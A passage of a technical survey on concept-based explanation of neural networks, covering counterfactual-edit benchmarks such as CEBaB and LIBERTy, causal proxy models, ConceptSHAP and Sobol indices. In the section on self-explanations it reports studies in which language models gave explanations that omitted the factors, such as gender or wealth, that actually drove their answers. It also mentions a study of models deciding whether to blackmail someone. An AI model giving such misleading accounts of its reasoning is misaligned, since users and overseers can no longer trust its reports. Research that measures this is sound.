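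- S-Learner predicts the aspect labels of the review, estimates the classifier's output from them with a logistic regression, then switches one label and takes the difference.
- INLP repeatedly removes from the activations any direction that reveals the aspect.
- CausaLM trains a second language model that has unlearned the aspect.

The table gives the errors for BERT as a five-class classifier. "Random" is the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

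| Explainer | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ConExp | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

An ordinary TCAV score is one number for a whole class, but this test requires a value for every review and every star rating. The researchers therefore skipped the counting step and used the sensitivity, scaled to between −1 and 1 with tanh. They trained the CAV to separate reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. This CAV can't distinguish good service from bad, so the estimate is the same whether the edit improves the service or makes it worse.

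So the cosine distance of 1.00, the same as for random estimates, is unsurprising. The other two errors are nearly equal, as they would be for a method that always predicts no effect, so TCAV's estimates were probably close to zero. We can infer little from this about TCAV with a better-chosen direction. A CAV pointing from bad service to good service would be a fairer test.

Approx and S-Learner are the simplest methods apart from ConExp, yet they did better than most of the others. One reason is that both were given the intended change for each edit and predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM were given neither. Another is that the four aspects almost determine the rating. They recover over 90% of the classifiers' above-chance accuracy, so someone else's review with the same labels is a good substitute for an edited one. It would be a worse substitute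 if the classifier relied on something unlabelled.

Even the best results are modest. If TCAV's estimates were close to zero, the typical effect was about 0.8 in size, so S-Learner's L2 error of 0.74 is only slightly better than predicting no effect.

### Causal proxy models

None of these methods learned from the edited reviews. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used them to train a second network, the proxy, which predicts what the original classifier would do after an edit. The simpler version works in four steps:

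1. The proxy starts as a copy of the classifier.
2. It learns to give the same output as the classifier on unedited reviews.
3. For each edit pair, the researchers append a special token to the original review, which stands for a change such as "service becomes positive". The proxy learns to predict the classifier's output for the edited review, without seeing that review.
4. To explain a new review, they append the token and subtract the classifier's actual output from the proxy's prediction.

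The second version changes the network's activations instead of using a token. Each aspect gets its own slice of the activations, which for BERT is 192 numbers in the tenth layer. The researchers run the proxy on any other review with good service, copy the service slice into the run on the original review, and train the proxy to match the classifier's output for the edited text. The slice is the only source of information about the change, so the proxy has to store in it what matters about service.

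With 19,684 training pairs based on human edits, both versions reduced the L2 error for BERT to 0.45, from a previous best of 0.74. S-Learner only reached 0.73 with the same pairs, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. Because human edits are expensive, the researchers also paired each review with a different customer's review that matched it on every other aspect. With these pairs, the first version had an error of 0.63, still lower than that of the earlier methods.

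A proxy can also replace the classifier it explains, since it predicts ratings about as well. For an LSTM, an older type of network, the second version of the proxy had an error of 0.54 when explaining the original classifier and 0.42 when explaining itself. But every classifier needs its own proxy, and the proxy handles only the changes it was trained on. The training and test edits also came from the same pool of workers, so the proxy may have learned some of their editing habits.

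### Language models as editors

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-3 write an edited review for each test case and ran the classifier on it. This method required no training, and its L2 error for the LSTM was 0.49, lower than the second proxy's 0.54.

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on five classifiers, including two Llama 2 models. The prompt specified which aspect ChatGPT should change and which others it should hold fixed. Averaged over the classifiers and the three distances, the error was 0.30 with three examples in the prompt and 0.32 with none, compared with 0.58 for Approx. A much smaller model trained on human edits had the lowest error, 0.28.

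Generating text is slow, so Gat and colleagues also trained a network to find the most suitable existing review, which is up to 1,000 times faster. This method's error was 0.52, or 0.46 when they averaged the effects from ten matches. But averaging also reduced the error for randomly chosen reviews, from 0.66 to 0.54, so part of the gain from averaging comes from smoothing out noise.

They also introduced order-faithfulness, which is a weaker requirement than accurate estimation. If an explainer ranks service above noise, the true effect of service must be larger than that of noise. They proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always satisfy it, while methods that use only observed data can fail it. The proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals give the right output on average, which may not hold when a language model generates them.

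### Benchmarks with a known causal structure

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, argue that human edits are the wrong standard. People and language models both tend to make small wording changes, so a language model can score well by editing like a person. The researchers instead built three datasets in which they control how every text is produced: interviews with nurses about their work, posts describing symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. The classifiers predict workplace violence, the disease and the applicant's quality, respectively.

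Each dataset has at least eight concepts, linked by equations, so changing one concept can change others. In the nurse data, for example, the department code is 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + random noise, rounded to a whole number. Suppose the race code is 0 and the noise is 0.7. A male nurse (code 1) gets 1.6, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. If the researchers change the gender to female (code 0) and keep the noise, the result is 1.1, which rounds to 1, intensive care. GPT-4o then writes the counterfactual interview from the new values, including the new department, with the same template and personal background and no randomness in its choice of words.

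The researchers tested eight explanation methods on five models: DeBERTa, T5, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. The test sets contain about 3,250 pairs. The error is again the mean of the three distances. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons that the method gets right, and guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching texts by the activations of a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
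| Matching texts by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (symptom data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

This reverses the result on *CEBaB*, where edits by language models were far better than matching. Toker and colleagues say the edits failed because they followed Gemini's assumptions instead of the equations. That explanation seems incomplete. It implies that a prompt that lets the consequences of a change vary should do better than one that fixes all other concepts, but in their own comparison on the applicant data the first prompt did slightly worse, with an error of 0.57 against 0.54. The test may also favour matching because the matched texts come from GPT-4o and the same templates as the correct answers, while the edits come from a different model.

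The two benchmarks also measure different effects. When one concept is edited, *CEBaB* holds the other aspects fixed, while *LIBERTy* lets them change in response. Testing whether the word "female" itself affects a hiring model's predictions requires the kind of effect *CEBaB* measures.

Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly each model reacts to a concept by adding up the absolute changes in its class probabilities. For race in the applicant data, GPT-4o scored 0.417 and a trained DeBERTa scored 0.715, while the equations give 0.636. The researchers suspect that safety training made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic details. The evidence for this is mixed, because GPT-4o also reacted less than the trained models to some medical symptoms, and in the nurse data it reacted more strongly to race than any other model (0.724).

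The same group has since used edits to study how concepts influence each other in a model's judgement, in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026). They generate chains of counterfactuals, each an edit of the one before, and use them to estimate a graph of how a language model gets from concepts to its answer. They applied the method to three models, on tasks involving diagnosis, sentiment and grading other models' answers.

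### Comparing effects with the reasons a model gives

Edited text can also be used to check a language model's explanation of its own answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes a question that asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

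To turn this into a score, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept removed or changed. They collected 50 answers to each version. A concept's effect is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers before and after the edit, which is 0 if the two are the same. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between this effect and the share of explanations that named the concept as an influence, so the best possible score is 1.

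The researchers used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The intervals overlap too much to establish that the oldest model was the most faithful. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined. Its explanations never mentioned the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.64 on its answers, but always mentioned their tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. Without the information about wealth, GPT-4o often picked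 the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues conclude that its explanations hid the influence of safety training, which makes a model reluctant to judge people by their social group.

For Claude, all three concepts in this question had an effect of 0.03, so the explanations had no differences between effects to match. Its faithfulness score was still 0.45, which probably reflects the other questions, since the statistical model pools information across them. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without the effects themselves.

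More recent work tests whether models can learn to predict these effects. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two models on the results of experiments with edited prompts. They showed each model one of its own answers to a question that included a hint, and asked whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Both models' predictions were substantially more accurate than before training, although the training had not included hints.

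A model can also write the edit it expects to change its answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares ways of prompting for such edits on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. Asking the model to identify the decisive words before editing made its edits smaller and more similar to human ones, but less faithful to its behaviour. An edit that looks convincing to a person may therefore be a poor guide to what the model uses.

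### Edits that change too much

All these measurements depend on the edit changing only the intended concept. One pair in *CEBaB*'s published sample fails this condition. The edit was supposed to hide the ambiance, changing its label from negative to unknown, but it turned "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" into "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" This reversed the customer's whole opinion, and the rating rose from one star to five.

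The medical questions have a similar weakness. In one, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. The sentence that describes her as alert also describes her as anorexic, and the question is about how to treat her condition. If the edit removed both facts, the effect may be due to the anorexia. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

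The most direct check is to have other people label the edited text. In *CEBaB*, the majority label matched the goal of the edit in 99% of cases. This confirms that the intended aspect changed, but not that everything else stayed the same. *CEBaB* also compared 176 pairs of edits, each pair sharing an original and a goal. Within most pairs, the overall ratings differed by at most one star, which is tolerable noise for an average but a lot for a single review. For *LIBERTy*, 13 annotators found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, though only 85% in the applicant data. They rated the plausibility of the counterfactuals 4.44 out of 5.

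Software can do some of this work. When preparing training data for their matching network, Gat and colleagues ran a classifier for every aspect and discarded edits that changed any aspect other than the intended one. Such a filter can't catch changes in anything that has no classifier, such as spelling.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem without listing the unwanted changes, by rewriting a text twice and comparing the two rewrites. The paper studies reward models, which score the answers of language models during training, but the method also works for classifiers. GPT-4o tends to correct typing errors even when told to change nothing else. One example tests whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score. The original review started with a vowel, was full of typing errors and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version started with a consonant,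 had no errors and scored −5.6. Comparing these two suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote its own version to start with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

Across a whole dataset, researchers added more and more typing errors to the reviews that started with a vowel. The estimate from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

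The second rewrite removes the bias if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score does not depend on the concept. If the editor adds enthusiastic detail when it makes a review positive but cuts detail when it makes one negative, the estimate still includes the effect of the difference in length.

An edit can also read unnaturally, and a model may respond to that. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied edits to the written reasoning, rather than the input, of language models deciding whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserted sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or took from another context had little effect on the decision, and the models often ignored or corrected them. Replacements that the model itself generated at that point in its reasoning changed its plan more often. If edits to inputs work the same way, a clumsy edit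 could make an important concept look unimportant.

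## Dividing credit among concepts with ConceptSHAP and Sobol indices

Most of the scores so far measure one concept at a time. They don't show whether a list of concepts covers most of what a network relies on, or how to divide credit among concepts that overlap. ConceptSHAP and Sobol indices start from a whole set of concepts. ConceptSHAP divides the accuracy recoverable from the set among the concepts, while Sobol indices divide the variation in the network's output when the concepts are weakened at random.

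### Completeness

ConceptSHAP builds on completeness, which Yeh and colleagues compute in four steps:

1. They calculate the concept scores. At each position in the layer's grid, they take the dot product of the activations with each concept vector. They set low values to zero, since a low value only means that the concept is absent there, and rescale the scores at each position to a common length. With ten concepts, the 25,088 activations of an image in VGG-16's fifth convolution layer would become 490 scores.
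2. They train a map *g* that turns these scores back into a full set of activations. In their experiments, *g* is a small neural network with 500 hidden units.
3. They feed the rebuilt activations into the rest of the original network, *h*, and measure how often it predicts the correct class.
4. They rescale this accuracy so that 0 stands for random guessing and 1 for the network's own accuracy.

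For a set of concepts *C*, the formula is:

η(*C*) = (*A*(*C*) − *a*) / (*A* − *a*)

Here *A*(*C*) is the best accuracy that any map *g* can reach from the scores of the concepts in *C*, *A* is the network's accuracy, and *a* is the accuracy of random guessing. If a two-class network is right 90% of the time and the best *g* is right 80% of the time, the completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75.

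Training a new classifier directly on the concept scores would be simpler, but the result would depend much less on the original network. Keeping *h* means the rebuilt activations have to work with the network's later layers. It also saves computation, because only *g* needs training.

The accuracy in this formula is measured against the true labels, so the 80% in the example could include images that the network itself got wrong. In that case, the concepts explain the task better than they explain the network. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by replacing the true labels with the network's predictions.

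### Concepts that only work together

A set of concepts can be complete even if every smaller subset of it has a completeness of 0. Yeh and colleagues show this with XOR ("exclusive or"). Suppose that two concepts each occur in half of the images, independently of each other, and that the network predicts class 1 when exactly one of them is present. Someone who knows only whether one of the concepts is present can do no better than guess the class, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0, but together they have a completeness of 1. Similarly, if the class depends on whether an odd number of ten such concepts is present, any nine of them have a completeness of 0 and all ten have a completeness of 1.

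A derivative can miss such concepts. For two concepts with strengths *c*₁ and *c*₂, a smooth version of XOR is *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 2*c*₁*c*₂, whose derivative with respect to *c*₁ is 1 − 2*c*₂. This derivative is 1 when the second concept is absent and −1 when it is present. Each case accounts for half of the images in class 1, so the TCAV score is 0.5, the same as for an irrelevant concept. A list of concepts with high TCAV scores may also leave most of the network's predictions unexplained, because TCAV doesn't test the list as a whole.

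### From completeness to shares

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness of a set among its members, using the Shapley value from game theory. Imagine adding the concepts to an empty set one by one and recording how much each raises the completeness. The increase depends on which concepts are already there, so ConceptSHAP averages it over every possible order. For a set of *m* concepts, the share of concept *i* is:

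*s*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] × [η(*S* with *i*) − η(*S*)]

The sum runs over all subsets *S* that don't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of concepts in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the concepts in *S* come before *i*.

Two concepts can be added in only two orders. Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.6, the mane alone has 0.5, and both together have 0.8.

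| Order | Increase from stripes | Increase from the mane |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes first | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mane first | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average (the ConceptSHAP share) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

In the XOR example, each concept adds nothing when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so both get 0.5.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the credit that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the completeness of the whole set, as 0.45 and 0.35 add up to 0.8.
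- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every subset get the same share.
- Dummy: a concept that adds nothing to any subset gets 0.
- Additivity: if a completeness score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each concept's share is the same weighted sum of its shares under those scores.

The axioms make the division consistent, but they don't guarantee that completeness is the right quantity to divide.

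To find which concepts help with a particular class, Yeh and colleagues calculate a completeness score for each class from its validation images, using the map *g* that they trained on all classes. They then divide this score among the concepts in the same way as the global score. Because of additivity, a concept's global share equals the average of its class shares, weighted by the number of images in each class.

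Class shares are harder to interpret than global ones. The denominator is the network's above-chance accuracy over all classes, so the completeness for one class can exceed 1. With 50 classes, random guessing is right 2% of the time. If the network has an accuracy of 90% overall and 99% on zebras, and the concepts recover all of its accuracy, the completeness for zebras is 0.97/0.88 = 1.10. A class share can also be negative, because *g* maximises accuracy over all classes, and adding a concept that separates horses from donkeys might make it misclassify a few more zebras.

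### Approximating the shares

The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows. A set of 53 concepts has about nine quadrillion subsets, and the definition requires a separate *g* for each. Yeh and colleagues instead estimated the Shapley values with kernelSHAP, an existing method that measures the score for a sample of subsets, then fits a weighted linear model that predicts the score from the concepts a subset contains. The model's coefficients are the estimated shares. Another common method is to add the concepts in a few hundred random orders and average the increase in score from each concept. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* that such approximations may slightly break some of the axioms.

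### Shapes, animals and film reviews

In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, an algorithm also finds the concepts, by training their vectors together with *g* to make the set as complete as possible. Two further terms in the objective pull each vector towards the image patches most similar to it and push different vectors apart, so that people can recognise what each one stands for.

The researchers first tried this on artificial images with up to 15 shapes in random colours and positions. Each image had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended on only five of the shapes, in some cases through XOR. The researchers then asked 20 graduate students which shape the ten patches closest to each concept had in common. Eight students judged each method. They identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal component analysis, 3.75 for simple clustering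 and 3.0 for a version of ACE that used the same patches. This is good evidence that the search finds relevant concepts, but the experiment doesn't test whether ConceptSHAP divides the credit among them correctly.

The second experiment used photographs of 50 kinds of animals and an Inception-V3 network with 90% accuracy. The search produced 70 concepts, and 53 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates, whose vectors had a dot product above 0.95. Many of the concepts were important for several classes. An oval head with large round black eyes was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels, and a grass texture was important for rabbits, squirrels and bobcats. When listing the top concepts for a class, the researchers left out those whose closest patches did not match the concept vector well, so the list can omit a concept with a large share because people would find it hard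 to interpret.

The grass concept may owe some of its share to confounding, since these animals often appear on grass.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained a network to classify film reviews as negative or positive, again with 90% accuracy. They found four concepts, each based on passages of ten words, with a combined completeness of 0.97. They then took five random phrases from the 500 closest to a concept and added them to the end of every test review. Without the added phrases, the average prediction was 0.516, where higher values are more positive.

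| Concept | Frequent words | ConceptSHAP share | Average prediction with added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | movies, like, see | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The four shares add up to 0.901, but the efficiency axiom requires 0.97. Rounding could account for less than 0.01 of the gap. Yeh and colleagues don't explain the gap, but they say they estimated the shares by regression, so the published values may be approximations. Four concepts have only 16 subsets, few enough to calculate the shares exactly. Adding up the shares is a quick check on any published ConceptSHAP result that also reports the completeness of the set.

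As expected, the added phrases lowered the predictions for the two negative concepts and raised them for the two positive ones. But the sizes of the effects aren't in the same order as the shares. Concept 2 has the largest share, yet it lowered the average prediction by only 0.152, while concept 1 lowered it by 0.413. Concept 4 has the smallest share, less than half that of concept 2, but it raised the average prediction by 0.162, a slightly larger change than concept 2 produced.

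Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 helps with mildly negative reviews, which concept 1 doesn't explain well. That would fit the definition of a share, which measures how much a concept helps to recover the correct labels across all the reviews. A weak signal that settles many uncertain cases can therefore get a larger share than a strong signal in reviews that are already easy to classify. Adding the phrases measures something closer to a causal effect, but crudely, since five unrelated phrases at the end of a review make an odd text. ConceptSHAP had the largest error when the *CEBaB* researchers used it to predict the effects of edits to single reviews, which may be partly because a share, unlike a causal effect, has no sign and isn't a change in the output.

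### The other concepts and the map

A concept's share depends on the other concepts in the set, so shares from different sets are not comparable. In the zebra example, with the same network throughout, stripes get 0.6 if they are the only concept and 0.45 if the set also includes the mane. If the set instead contains stripes and "zebra hide", which carries the same information, each gets 0.3. An algorithm that splits a concept into several similar ones can therefore make it look unimportant. Removing near-duplicates only partly solves this problem, because two vectors with a dot product of 0.9 may still overlap a great deal.

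The shares also depend on how powerful *g* is. Suppose the class is the XOR of two concepts and only a linear step follows the chosen layer. A linear *g* can get at most three of the four combinations right, which gives a completeness of 0.5 and shares of 0.25. A *g* with a hidden layer can get all four right, which doubles both shares. But it does so by computing XOR itself, so the result doesn't show that the original network combined the concepts this way. The same objection applies to complex surrogate models in general.

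A powerful *g* may also extract a lot of information from meaningless directions. In the VGG-16 example, the 490 scores could carry plenty of information about an image even if the ten concept vectors were random. For comparison, Yeh and colleagues trained vectors without the completeness term, and these were much less complete. An analyst with a different set of concepts should also measure the completeness of the same number of random directions and train *g* at several sizes.

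Despite these weaknesses, a low completeness score is a useful warning. If a list of concepts has a completeness of 0.4, it leaves out most of what the network's accuracy depends on, however convincing the individual concepts look. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) adapted completeness for use outside classification, to measure how fully a set of behaviour patterns describes what groups of software agents do when they learn to act together in simulated environments.

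### Credit for a concept that the network ignores

Feng and colleagues proved a theorem that makes the problem of confounding precise. They consider a single concept that is either present or absent and a network with two classes. If *p* is the network's prediction, coded as 1 for "zebra" and −1 for anything else, the best accuracy that one can recover from the concept is:

1/2 + 1/2 × Σ |E[*p* | *c*]| × P(*c*)

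The sum has one term for images with the concept and one for images without it. The formula depends only on how often the concept and the prediction occur together, so any concept correlated with the prediction gets credit, even if the network doesn't use it.

The earlier example of 100 photographs shows how large this credit can be. The network did not use grass, so grass has a causal effect of zero, but it appeared in 40 of the 50 photographs with a zebra and in 10 of the 50 without. The average of *p* is (40 − 10)/50 = 0.6 for photographs with grass and −0.6 for those without. The recoverable accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.8, which gives grass a completeness of 0.6 after rescaling.

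Grass keeps part of its credit even when the set includes stripes, the concept that the network does use. Suppose that stripes appear in exactly the photographs with zebras, so their completeness is 1 with or without grass. Grass adds 0.6 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its share is 0.3, and stripes get 0.7. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because it only applies to a concept that adds nothing to any subset, and grass adds 0.6 to the empty one. An analyst can detect such a case by removing only grass from the full set and measuring the completeness, which here stays at 1.

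The theorem assumes that the input to *g* shows with certainty whether the concept is present. In practice, *g* only receives scores computed from the activations, so grass can receive credit only if the layer encodes it. This is a weak safeguard because networks often encode information they don't use, like the verb tense in the first section's experiment.

Feng and colleagues derive their own measures from three axioms. The first requires that a concept's influence be a sum over the individual examples. The second requires that the total stay the same when an example is split into two identical ones that share its probability. The third requires that an example count for more when the concept and the prediction agree. Two of the resulting measures are simple averages, which they call necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how often the concept is present when the network predicts the class,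 and sufficiency is how often the network predicts the class when the concept is present. For grass and zebras, both are 40 out of 50.

These measures require only labels and predictions, so they work for any model. Feng and colleagues compared a logistic regression and a random forest that both classified photographs with 87% accuracy. For the class "chair", the forest was more sensitive to the concept "leather" than the regression was, which didn't match the true labels. Such a comparison is an easy way to find suspicious associations, but it can't show that leather causes the prediction.

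According to Feng and colleagues, completeness measures sufficiency and TCAV measures necessity, but their proof for TCAV holds only under narrow conditions. It uses the average sensitivity instead of the fraction of sensitivities that are positive, and it covers only a layer followed by a single linear step. It also requires the activations of every image in the class to point in nearly the same direction as the class weights. The angle between them must be less than about 3 degrees for TCAV and necessity to agree within 0.1. On most networks it is therefore safer to read a TCAV score as the fraction of positive sensitivities than as a measure of necessity.

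### Shapley values for the network's output

Shapley values can also divide a change in the network's output rather than recovered accuracy. Li and colleagues do this in CONE-SHAP, which treats the segments of an image as the players. The value of a group of segments is the drop in the class logit when those segments are missing. To avoid testing every possible group, the method considers only the segments that are adjacent to a given segment or look similar to it. It then averages the results over the images of a class to give each concept a score for that class.

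The CONE-SHAP researchers mainly object that earlier scores, including ConceptSHAP, apply to a whole class. A steering wheel may be important for recognising cars, but it can't have contributed to the prediction for a photograph in which it isn't visible. CONE-SHAP therefore scores concepts separately for each photograph. A segment that the network doesn't use should also get a score near zero, unless the hole left by removing it affects the prediction.

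### Random masks on concept strengths

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) weakens concepts inside the network instead of making holes in the image. The method takes random crops from images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong. It then applies non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each crop's activations as a sum of the same few concept vectors, each multiplied by a strength of zero or more. For example, one crop might be 2 × stripes + 0.5 × grass. The researchers used 25 concepts.

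To measure importance, they draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept and multiply the concept's strength by it. Each set of these numbers is called a mask. They add up the weakened concepts to get new activations and run the rest of the network on them. The class logit *Y* varies across masks, and a concept's Sobol index is the share of this variance that it accounts for. The index comes from sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to find which inputs of a complicated model matter most.

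There are two versions. If *M*ᵢ is the random number for concept *i*, the first-order index is:

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *M*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*)

This measures how much the average output changes with concept *i* alone. The total index also includes every interaction between concept *i* and the others:

*T*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all masks except *M*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

The variance in the numerator comes from varying concept *i* while all the other concepts stay fixed. The total index is never smaller than the first-order index, and a large gap between them means the concept's effect depends on other concepts. CRAFT uses the total index.

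XOR is the extreme case. For an image with both concepts at full strength, the smooth version of XOR gives *Y* = *M*₁ + *M*₂ − 2*M*₁*M*₂. The average of *Y* over *M*₂ is 0.5 whatever the value of *M*₁, and vice versa, so the first-order index is 0 for both concepts. All of the variance comes from their interaction, so both total indices are 1, and the total index detects the concepts where TCAV does not. Total indices can add up to more than 1, as they do here, because each concept in an interaction gets full credit for it, whereas ConceptSHAP would split the credit between them.

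When concepts don't interact, each concept's two indices are equal, but they give its share of the logit's variance, not its share of the logit. Suppose stripes add 3 to the zebra logit and the mane adds 4, so *Y* = 3*M*₁ + 4*M*₂. Variance grows with the square of a contribution, so the indices are 9/25 = 0.36 for stripes and 16/25 = 0.64 for the mane. They would be the same if the mane lowered the logit by 4 instead.

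### Calculating the indices

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, had earlier used the same indices for regions of an image, and the calculation carries over to concepts. One draws two tables, each with *N* masks. For every concept, one makes a copy of the first table in which only that concept's column comes from the second table. Comparing the outputs for the original and the copy shows what changes when only this concept changes:

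*T*ᵢ ≈ (sum of the squared differences in output) / (2*N* × Var(*Y*))

Computing both the first-order and total indices for *d* concepts takes *N*(*d* + 2) runs of the network, where *N* is the number of masks. With 32 masks and 25 concepts, that is 864 runs, each through only the layers after the chosen one. The masks come from a sequence that covers the possible values more evenly than independent random draws, so fewer are needed.

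To see how quickly the estimates settle, the researchers divided images into 49 regions and compared the ranking after 10,000 runs with rankings after fewer runs. The rank correlation was 0.8 after 1,000 runs and 0.97 after 7,000. A quick estimate may therefore be good enough to find the main concepts, but not to decide between two with similar indices.

### Evidence for Sobol indices

*CRAFT* directly compares Sobol indices with TCAV scores by removing and adding concepts. Fel and colleagues ranked the concepts of a ResNet50 network by each measure, removed them in that order from the rebuilt activations, and measured how fast the logit fell. They also started with no concepts and added them back. They used 100,000 images and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The logit fell and rose faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking, and this also held for three other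 ways of finding the concepts. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents the same result in support of the method.

The comparison favours Sobol indices in two ways. First, it removes a concept by setting its strength to zero, which is the extreme case of the masking that the index measures, whereas TCAV measures the effect of a tiny change. Second, CRAFT usually works on activations that the network has already averaged over all positions, with only a linear step left, so every TCAV score is 0 or 1. If the researchers counted signs as in the original score, TCAV could hardly rank the concepts.

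Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT's explanations help people. Participants studied a network's predictions with explanations, then predicted its answers for new images. On a task about noticing bias in a network that tells huskies from wolves, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as those who had seen none, compared with 1.15 times for ACE. For a network that classifies leaves, a task too difficult for untrained people, the figures were 1.15 for CRAFT and 1.05 for ACE. For two similar species of fox, both methods made people less accurate (0.87 for CRAFT and 0.78 for ACE). The results support CRAFT as a whole, but they don't show how much the Sobol index contributed, because CRAFT and ACE also find different concepts.

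A later paper by some of the same researchers, *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023), weakens the case for Sobol indices in the last layers. It treats every importance score as a measure of how the output responds to changes in the concept strengths, and compares eight of them. When only a linear step follows the layer, the logit is a constant plus the sum of the concepts' contributions, where each contribution is the concept's strength multiplied by a fixed weight. The best order for removing concepts is then from the largest contribution to the smallest.

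Fel and colleagues proved that four methods always produce this order. The simplest is occlusion, which sets one concept to zero and records the drop in the logit. The others are the gradient multiplied by the concept's strength, integrated gradients, and RISE, which averages the output over random masks that keep the concept. Sobol indices are not among the four because they can rank a concept first even when removing it raises the logit. In the example with stripes and the mane, this happens to the mane if stripes raise the logit by 3 and the mane lowers it by 4. They used integrated gradients for the rest of their study.

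### Signs, masks and missing concepts

The missing sign is the easiest problem to fix. The 2021 study proposes multiplying the total index by −1 if removing the region raises the output. But on photographs of single objects, the signed index was worse than the unsigned one at identifying regions whose removal quickly lowers the prediction. For ResNet50, the average prediction during removal was 0.145 with the signed index and 0.121 with the unsigned one (lower is better). It may therefore be best to keep the index unsigned and report the direction of the effect next to it.

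The choice of masks also matters. When Fel and colleagues applied Sobol indices to the words of film reviews, the masks deleted half of the words on average. Deleting one word at a time identified the important words better, scoring 0.531 on the language model BERT, compared with 0.662 for the Sobol indices (again, lower is better). With masks that deleted far fewer words, the Sobol score improved to 0.527. An index therefore describes how the network responds to a particular kind of masking. The same probably applies to concepts, since masks that weaken all 25 at once can produce activations unlike those of any real image.

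Unlike completeness, Sobol indices can avoid crediting a concept just because it often appears with a class. If the later layers don't use the grass direction, weakening grass doesn't change the output, and its index is 0 no matter how often grass and zebras appear together. This protects against confounding only if the concept vector is accurate. A "grass" vector that partly represents stripes will still get credit for them.

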